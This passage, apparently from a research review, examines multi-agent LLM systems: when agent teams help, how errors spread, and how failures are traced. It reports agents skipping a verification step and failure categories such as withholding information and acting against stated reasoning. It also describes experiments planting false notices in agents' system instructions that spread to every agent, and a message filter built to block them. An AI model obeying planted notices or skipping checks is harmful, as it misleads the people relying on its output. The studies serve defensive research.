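The most reliable predictor in the study was how well a single agent already did. Once its success rate passed about 45%, adding agents usually didn't help. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, this threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

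The threshold partly reflects the room for improvement, which is greater when a single agent succeeds a third of the time than when it usually succeeds. The threshold also means that a design can become outdated even if the task stays the same. If a new model raises the single-agent score from 35% to 60%, a team of agents that used to help may only add cost. But a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents solved only 34.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and adding an orchestrator made the result worse.

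Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts scores from the language model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as message traffic. On combinations left out of the fit, it explained 37% of the variation in scores, or 41% with a different measure of ability. A simpler version with only general ability, tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little. The full version was more useful for choosing between arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of the left-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a prediction from ability alone. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores on an unfamiliar benchmark is much harder.

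The study's figures for error amplification are easy to misread. Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about an earlier version of the study, that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator held this to 4.4 times. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The paper instead defines the same figures as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. On that measure, hybrid teams scored 5.1 and decentralized teams 7.8.

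The number of failed tasks rose far less. In the paper, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent agents, for instance, failed 63% of tasks, while single agents failed 53%. Having an orchestrator review its workers' answers does seem to help. It reduced the rate of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established from a baseline of 16% to 25% down to 8.3%. This is some evidence that splitting a task doesn't always lose context, at least when the task is short. Experiments that plant a specific mistake and follow it measure more directly how errors spread.

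### Research and other broad searches

Anthropic reported a much larger gain in June 2025 from the system behind Claude's Research feature (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*). The orchestrator, Claude Opus 4, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five workers at once, which run on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Each worker searches with its own context and returns only what seems most important.

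This system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. That is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become 76. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and didn't. Running the workers and their searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

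The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Anthropic did not hold the budget equal, so some of the gain probably comes from using nearly four times as many tokens. The gain also depends on the type of question. A list of board members can be divided by company, whereas a typical BrowseComp-Plus question has one obscure answer, and an orchestrator made no difference there. Early versions of Anthropic's system also wasted effort, in one case starting 50 workers for a simple question. The developers fixed such problems mainly by rewriting the prompts.

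Anthropic recommends teams for tasks with many complex tools, while Kim and colleagues found that coordination became less worthwhile as the number of tools grew. This apparent disagreement may come from how tools are assigned. In Kim and colleagues' controlled study, every arrangement had the same tools, so splitting the task didn't leave any model with fewer tools to choose from. If a developer gives each worker only the few tools it needs, choosing between them becomes easier.

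Looking for security flaws is another task that divides well, since missing a flaw in one file doesn't spoil the search in another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned, and within the area both searched, the number of tokens used per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Letting agents choose where to look therefore uncovered flaws that the fixed assignments missed, but the comparison doesn't show that coordination reduced the number of tokens needed to find each flaw.

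### Programming, where the pieces depend on one another

Programs are harder to divide, because a change in one file can break another. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* compares single agents with orchestrators and workers on building entire programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, workers raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, and the study found three explanations for it:

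- **Checking:** Some tasks include a finished reference program whose behaviour the agent has to reproduce. Adding one sentence that told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to try out this program first recovered most of the gain on hard tasks, at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checks its own work more, and workers helped it less.
- **Fresh context:** In long runs, a single agent that regularly started again with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its old conversation. This was true in every comparison.
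- **Tidier code:** Teams wrote more files and shorter functions, and their programs were closer in structure to the originals.

Developers can get the first two benefits without a team by changing the prompt or restarting the agent. Workers are therefore most useful when a single agent stops checking too early or keeps editing through a long session without much improvement, or when the task benefits from code in separate modules. A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns.

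Instead of using a team, a developer can also have one model think for longer. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests comparing a team with the same model at a higher effort setting before paying for the team.

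Agents that share work as equals do worse than agents working alone. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Yang attributes this to poor coordination, since the same agents code well by themselves.

Appointing an orchestrator in a prompt isn't enough to solve that problem. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a web-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, a second specified the teams (such as programming, art and play testing), and a third named one agent "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it.

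The prompt made little difference, and every version produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace that didn't suit human players. The model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked together. In the groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them into the shared program, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by each keeping to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged changes often and also worked a lot on shared files. Every group had at least ten agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent would have built a better game.

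In an early version, where all the agents started at once, 18 of 30 also gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they see the same information. An orchestrator can prevent this duplication by assigning different work in each brief, but calling a model an orchestrator doesn't ensure that it will do so.

### Anthropic's advice to remove workers

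Sixteen months after describing its research system, Anthropic advised many of its business customers to use fewer workers. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) describes companies where each team had built its own worker, so the system came to resemble the company's organisation chart. One company's customer service agent had a dozen specialists. The agent was slow, and the company struggled to give it a consistent tone.

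Anthropic recommends moving such specialists into the main agent as skills, which are written instructions for one kind of job that the agent loads only when it needs them. The agent keeps the full conversation while it follows the specialist's instructions. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* gives the example of a customer returning a product, where the agent may need the order history, the current shopping cart and the product catalogue. If each belongs to a different worker, the system has to hand the customer over mid-task or give several workers the same access.

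The advice has three exceptions. Anthropic still recommends workers when:

1. measurements show that a single agent gets worse because its context is too full;
2. several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards;
3. a single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions contradict one another.

In Anthropic's comparisons, a single agent with skills often gave better results than a team of specialist agents, and often at a lower cost. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, with customers it doesn't name. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German report on Anthropic's advice against using too many subagents, says one customer measured roughly double the speed after switching to a single agent. The report also describes a support agent that became faster but started answering a question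 about a delivery date by itself. It had previously asked a shipping specialist to look up the date, and this division of work forced a check that the single agent could skip.

To catch such losses, Anthropic suggests collecting about ten sample tasks with known good answers before changing anything, then removing one worker at a time and running each task more than once. In one example, a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. Cornelißen reports that the company recommends dividing any remaining workers by the context they need instead of by subject. Two unrelated research questions can go to separate workers, as can a review that should be done without knowing how the result was produced. An invoice worker and a returns worker that keep needing details of the same order should probably be one agent.

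### How much information reaches the top

Anthropic's advice leaves open how large a task has to be before a second level of agents is worthwhile. Rong He offers a calculation, based on one author's analysis of public logs. The calculation starts with *N* findings, such as facts from files or web pages, and asks how many reach the final answer:

*Y* = *C*<sup>*k*</sup> × μ<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *N*<sup>1−δ</sup>

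- *Y* is the expected number of findings that reach the root.
- *k* is the number of levels. With one level, a single agent reads everything. With two, workers read the findings and the root reads their reports.
- *C* = 0.571 is the chance that an agent carries forward a finding when it is the only one in front of it. The estimate comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, which the agent used or mentioned in its next turn 57.1% of the time.
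- μ = 0.939 is the chance that a worker understands its brief. In 1,012 logs from other multi-agent systems, about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its purpose.
- δ = 0.34 describes crowding. An agent with *b* findings carries each one forward with probability *C* × *b*<sup>−δ</sup>, so the chance falls as *b* grows.

If there are 100 findings, a single agent keeps each with probability 0.571 × 100<sup>−0.34</sup>, or about 12%, so 11.9 reach the answer on average. With two levels, ten workers read ten findings each, and a root agent reads their ten reports. The worker and the root each keep a given finding with probability 0.571 × 10<sup>−0.34</sup>, or about 26%. The worker also has a 0.939 chance of understanding its brief, so on average about 100 × 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.939, or 6.4, findings reach the answer.

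Giving each worker a smaller context doesn't increase the total number of findings that survive, because each finding now has to pass two rounds of selection. The crowding loss is the same for any number of levels, and each extra level multiplies the number of surviving findings by another 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. If only that number mattered, one agent would always be best.

The benefit of more levels lies in protecting the root. A worker's context disappears when the worker finishes, but a mistake in the root's context stays there for the rest of the task. Suppose each item the root reads has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that the root reads no wrong item is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%, with one level, and 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, with two. He multiplies this chance by the number of findings to compare the options:

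| Levels | Items the root reads | Findings delivered | Chance of an uncorrupted root | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | about 5 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

The second level removes 90 items from what the root has to read, while the third removes only about five more and again loses nearly half the findings. The best number of levels grows very slowly with the size of the task. With a 2% error rate, it is three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

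The calculation gives a worker's report the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding, although the report draws on ten of them. If workers passed on every error, the root would receive no fewer errors with two levels than with one. The extra level protects the root only if workers notice mistakes or leave them out of their reports. The calculation also counts any wrong item as total failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh, since a long task can usually succeed despite one wrong fact.

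He lists other limits. The value of *C* comes only from the step between search results and the agent's next turn, but the formula also applies it to whole reports. Results the agent had no use for count as losses, so the true loss is probably smaller. The formula assumes that each finding survives independently, but a summary can drop several related facts together. The search logs come from one design of research agent, and the estimate of μ rests mostly on benchmark tests of one multi-agent system.

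The formula also assumes that a model summarises the findings at every level. In the contracts system, a program collects the records in a table instead, so the formula mainly shows how much could be lost if a developer replaced that table with written summaries.

### What coding agents do in practice

Adding a level can also save money, because a single agent rereads its growing context as it works. In the Claude Code and Codex logs that He analysed, the number of input tokens grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, so a session twice as long used about 2.6 times as many. Two levels keep each context shorter. By He's estimate, the savings outweigh the losses from the extra level above about 403 findings, while a single agent delivers more findings for the same budget below that point.

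Most sessions are far smaller. The median Claude Code session had 22 tool results and the median Codex session had 40. Depending on which estimates go into the formula, between 0.7% and 11.3% of the 7,244 sessions were large enough to justify workers on cost. In practice, 7.8% of sessions started workers, never more than one level deep. That share falls within the predicted range, but the range is too wide to confirm the formula precisely. Without the cost of tokens, two or more levels would have been best for 70% of sessions under He's formula.

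The agents also didn't delegate at the times the formula recommends. They mostly delegated in the first rounds of a session, though part of this pattern may arise because sessions that never delegate make up a growing share of those still running. After accounting for how long a session had been running, doubling the amount of text from tool results was associated with 3% lower odds of starting a worker, so there is no sign that a filling context prompted agents to ask for help. In three-quarters of the rounds where agents started workers, they started only one, so even the sessions that delegated rarely spread work across several workers at once.

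## How does one component's mistake spread, and can its source be found?

If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 950 tries. In the contracts run, a small model that reads each contract correctly 99% of the time has a 2% chance of getting all 400 records right.

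This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. Later components do correct some, but the number varies widely between experiments, largely because the researchers studied different kinds of error. Tracing a failure to its source is difficult. In tests published in October 2026, the best models identified the responsible step in about half of the short logs and two-fifths of the long ones.

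### Adding repairs to the arithmetic

Suppose a result passes through a chain of stages. Each stage turns a right result into a wrong one with probability *e*, and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. If *w<sub>n</sub>* is the share of wrong results after *n* stages, then

*w*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (1 − *r*) × *w<sub>n</sub>* + *e* × (1 − *w<sub>n</sub>*).

The first term is the old errors that survive the next stage, and the second is the new ones. The share stops changing when each stage repairs as many errors as it adds, which happens at *w* = *e*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.2, that is 20%.

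| Stages | Wrong results with no repair | Wrong results with *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |

Either halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate would lower the final share from 20% to 11%. A long chain can therefore be fairly reliable even if its stages make mistakes, as long as they also correct them.

The formula is a simplification. It treats a result as either right or wrong, although a date that is off by a day usually does less damage than a total that is off by a million. It gives every stage the same repair rate, but a stage can repair an error only if it has some evidence against it. The interpreter that adds up the penalties never receives the clauses, so its repair rate is zero. The formula also assumes that the stages are independent, but two stages that run on the same model may overlook the same things.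 Finally, it describes a chain, where each stage passes one result to the next, whereas in a tree one mistake by the orchestrator can reach every worker at once.

### Four failures in the contracts system

The krona error, in which the small model recorded kronor as euros, is an example of a wrong value passed on as fact. It affects one record out of 400, but that record accounts for more than half of the final figure.

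A misread brief causes errors in many places. Suppose the orchestrator asks for the "maximum penalty", meaning the most the firm could owe under the contract, and the small model takes it to mean the largest single instalment. All 400 calls use the same brief, so most of the records will probably contain the same mistake. By He's estimate, about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its purpose, which suggests that this is not rare. A checker given the same wording may misread it too. Engineers call this a common-mode error, in which several components make the same mistake because they share a model, a prompt or a source.

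A caveat can get lost between components even when every number is right. For example, a worker may find that a contract ends on 31 January unless the firm lets it renew. If the record has a field for the date but not the condition, the orchestrator receives only the date. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a forecasting system whose components ran in sequence. The later components settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

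The last kind of failure is a crash reported as success. Suppose one contract is a poor scan, and the program that converts files to text returns an empty page without an error. The small model receives a brief and no clauses, and returns a valid record with no expiry date and no penalty clause. The system has 400 files and 400 records, so counting them doesn't reveal the problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can carry on to a wrong result. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without an error signal.

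### How often later models repair a mistake

In 2024, researchers put deliberately faulty agents into teams and found that hierarchical teams lost the least accuracy. Newer experiments follow individual errors from one agent to the next, so they measure the spread more directly than Kim and colleagues' amplification figures, which estimate extra work.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used both a program and a model to check the claims against reference facts. They used these checks to calculate a hallucination score between 0 and 1, with lower scores meaning fewer unsupported claims.

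In 250 runs with three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In 250 runs with two models, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next to see what happened to each claim.

| What the next model did | First to second model | Second to third model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
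| Weakened a false claim | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept a false claim | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made a false claim worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted a claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Models corrected false claims far more often than they made them worse, but part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. Judging by the published averages, the main runs always began with GPT-5.3, and the three-model chains always ended with Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest hallucination scores. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with Llama had hallucination scores of 0.263 and 0.271, compared with 0.326 and 0.338 for chains ending with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers seems to help, but this accounts for only a little more than half of the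 improvement in the three-model chains.

The repairs also removed correct information. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three models, as later models cut details or made them vaguer. A single model that could look up documents scored 0.352 on hallucination, worse than the chain, but 0.815 on factual accuracy, which was better. The researchers planned to test chains of five and seven models and to plant errors, but the paper reports results only for two and three models, without planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains.

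### How one false statement reaches every agent

Agents almost never corrected an error that looked like an instruction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, placing it in the first agent's system instructions. They tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks and counted how many agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, including in systems that had a reviewer.

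How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it moved forward one agent at a time. Where a central agent handed out the work, the error reached all the workers soon after the central agent adopted it. Where all the agents read one another's messages, the error took at most three steps to spread.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula similar to those for infectious diseases. In each round, an agent that relies on the error passes it to each of its readers with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. If each agent reads messages from *k* others, a rare error spreads at first when

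β × *k* > δ.

For irregular networks, the formula replaces *k* with the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which others. The formula is less useful for a one-way chain, where this eigenvalue is zero although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Fits to the experiments gave β between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ of at most 0.025. With a repair rate that low, the simple chain model also predicts poor results, with two-thirds ending up wrong if *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.025.

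How far the error spread also depended on where it started. When the researchers planted it in the central agent, it reached all the agents in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it in a worker, it reached 15.9% of the agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. The contracts system has the same weakness, because a mistake in the orchestrator's brief can spoil 400 records, while one worker's mistake usually spoils one.

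These results probably exaggerate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents are supposed to follow their system instructions and nothing in the task contradicted the notice. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did 46.7% of the time. The two experiments suggest that how often agents repair an error depends heavily on how authoritative the error seems and whether the next agent has evidence against it.

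### Filtering messages between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that examines each message before other agents receive it:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record pass through. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message.
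4. The filter either marks the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on its setting.

The researchers tested it in three frameworks by planting false claims, some disguised as company policy or urgent security fixes. They compared it with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it.

| Method | Final outputs free of the false claim | Usable outputs free of it | Tokens per such output |
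|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter that only marks uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter that checks uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter that checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The version of the filter that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim nearly tripled the token use but kept only another 5% of outputs clean. Some results were worse than the averages. In one framework, the version that used the fewest tokens kept just 58.3% of outputs clean when the false claim was disguised as policy.

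The filter made little difference when it identified false claims without blocking them: 3.1% of outputs were clean, compared with 2.2% without any filter. The filter also needs a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, so a firm with no independent record of its contracts can expect worse results.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

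In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use differences in how agents respond to a wrong input to predict the effect on the whole system. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. An observer model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1.

In a simplified example, a planted error changes a worker's input by 0.8. In earlier measurements, this worker's output usually changed by half as much as its input, so the predicted change in its report is 0.4. If the orchestrator passes on a quarter of any change, the final answer changes by 0.1. REPA does the same calculation for four kinds of error at once: false facts, unsupported claims, departures from the source and irrelevant content. It uses a table of numbers for each agent, because one kind of error in the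 input can cause another kind in the output. Where several paths lead to the final answer, it adds their contributions.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, debates and hierarchies. They ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final answer changed, and compared this ranking with the one REPA predicted. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84. A method that predicted the final change directly from the planted error averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than this method at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25. It could therefore help a developer choose the least vulnerable of several designs, but not estimate how often that design will fail.

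Its measurements also depend on the observer. In a separate check, the observer's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for false facts, moderately for unsupported claims, and less reliably for the other two kinds of error. The main predictions used all four kinds, scored with an earlier method that this check didn't cover.

The same study found that an error does more harm when all the agents receive it. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving the error to a single agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents could still work from the correct input.

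REPA can also help find a faulty agent. An agent may perform badly because it is faulty or because it received bad input, so REPA estimates how much of each agent's decline in performance comes from the agents before it, subtracts that amount, and picks the agent with the largest remaining decline. In a test where one agent had stopped working, REPA picked the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. But the fault was always in the first agent, which returned an obvious placeholder instead of an answer. The method also needs a fault-free run of the same question for comparison, which a developer investigating a new failure may not have.

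### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Developers investigating a failed run usually have no planted error to look for. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, gives them a shared list of possible failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from the traces of seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read about 150 traces, described the failures, and revised the categories until they could apply them consistently. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

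A language model then labelled a larger set of more than 1,600 traces. Its labels were 94% accurate when compared with the experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The percentages below are shares of all labelled failures, so they don't show how often a run fails.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
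| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
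| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Many of these failures can also occur with a single agent, which can repeat itself, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Failures to ask for clarification, use another agent's input or share information make up less than 10% of the total. The true share may be higher, because a reader can't easily spot a lost caveat in a trace without knowing what the worker originally found.

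The shares also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations, which together make up 20.7% of MAST's failures, require agents to share a process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since a worker can still repeat steps by itself, but a call tree would probably have a different mix of failures from the frameworks in the study. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied the same labels to newer agents, found that problems with checking were still common in failed software repairs. When agents had to consult a stronger model, many failures also involved ignoring its advice.

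A label describes something that happened in a run, but that may not be why the run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of agents investigating technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. If those successful runs had failed, a developer might have blamed the incorrect checking.

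### Naming the agent and the step

To repair a system, a developer needs to know which component made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can find this out from the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The short logs, of up to ten steps, come from systems that a program assembled for each question. The longer ones, of up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, which developers designed by hand.

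An error counts as decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling logs by this rule, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

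Newer models are much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on what appears to be about half of the logs. The table compares the best scores on each measure.

| Logs and measure | Random guess | Best GPT-4o method, 2025 | Best model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short logs, right agent | 29.1% | 54.3% | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
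| Short logs, right step | 19.1% | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Long logs, right agent | 12.0% | 55.2% | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Long logs, right step | 4.2% | 8.8% | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The newer percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the last figure represents about 11 correct answers out of 28. The gain since 2025 is too large to be chance, but small differences between the newer models mean little.

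Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the mistake than their answers show. Qwen 7B identified the faulty step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6%. Part of the gap probably comes from the classifier's training on labelled examples, which the model had not received. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30.2%.

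Another approach traces how information moved through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the wrong final answer and works back through the steps that supplied its information. A model marks where an error entered and where later steps repeated or corrected it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. It then selects up to four suspect steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. EMFA beat the best previous accuracy at identifying the exact step by 3.45 percentage points on the long logs and 4.40 on the short ones. It doesn't rerun the task, so its final decision is still a model's estimate of what would have happened.

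Automatic attribution is already useful when results are combined across many runs. Even the 2025 methods, which were often wrong about individual runs, correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. A developer could have used that result to decide which agent to improve first.

### Why blame is hard to assign

Accuracy is low, and some failures also have no single correct explanation. Suppose the small model labels kronor as euros in one contract and misses a penalty clause in another. Either mistake alone would make the total wrong. If a developer corrects one and lets the rest of the run continue as before, the total is still wrong, so neither mistake counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all later steps go right after a correction, which puts the blame on whichever mistake came first. But the contracts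 system can read both contracts in parallel, and the order then depends only on which call finished sooner.

When one mistake follows another, which one counts as the source depends on the definition used. Suppose the small model enters the wrong currency, and the checker compares the record with the clause but accepts it. Under Who&When's rule, the small model is at fault because its mistake came first and correcting it would have made the final answer right. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, defines the failing step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Under this definition, the checker is at fault because the run could still have succeeded if it had caught the error. Both conclusions are reasonable. The developer could use a better model to read the contracts, a better checker, or both, and the choice depends on cost as well as fault.

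A developer can test an explanation of a failure by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the steps that follow. One successful rerun proves little, because the models' replies vary. If the system already succeeds at the task 70% of the time, it will probably succeed on the rerun even if the correction did nothing. A fair test compares many runs with the correction to many without it. Rare failures require more runs to study. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

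A saved trace reduces the computing needed to test one component, because a program can return the recorded replies of all the others. The test shows whether the component would repeat its mistake with the same input, but not how the other components would have responded to a different output. Asking several models what caused a failure doesn't settle the question either, since judges in the *MAESTRO* tests disagreed about causes even when they had the same output and the correct answer.

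Failures can also appear when the firm has changed nothing. Suppose a provider updates the small model but keeps its name. The old version entered the end of the current term as the "expiry date". The new version accounts for renewal clauses and enters the end of the renewed term. Several contracts drop out of the list, and the total falls. The new model may well be reading the contracts more carefully, and the program still filters and adds correctly. The fault is in the brief, which worked only because of how the old model interpreted "expiry date". As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, accidents can arise from interactions between components even when each works as designed.

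A search of the failed trace may find no wrong step in such a case, because every step is defensible. The firm would have to compare the new records with old ones for the same contracts. It can do this only if it kept the old traces and noted the exact model version used for each call. If two models changed in the same week, it would need to test all four combinations of old and new versions, because the failure might occur only when both are new. If the provider has withdrawn an old version, the firm can no longer run some of those tests.

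## Can checks and repetition make the whole more reliable than its parts?

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed building a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail by running several copies of each part and passing on the result that most of them gave. The same method works for language models if the copies make different mistakes. But they often make the same ones, even when different companies built the models, so repetition helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A check that works differently from the model, such as a test or a proof checker, can improve reliability much more.

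### What a vote can do

Suppose three workers answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. If the workers always err together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single worker.

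Most real systems fall between these cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes them with a shared-failure model, in which some tasks make every worker more likely to err. The middle row below shows a simple case, in which all the workers fail on one task in twenty. These shared failures account for half of each worker's errors, and the other half are independent.

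| Errors | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Half shared | 90% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
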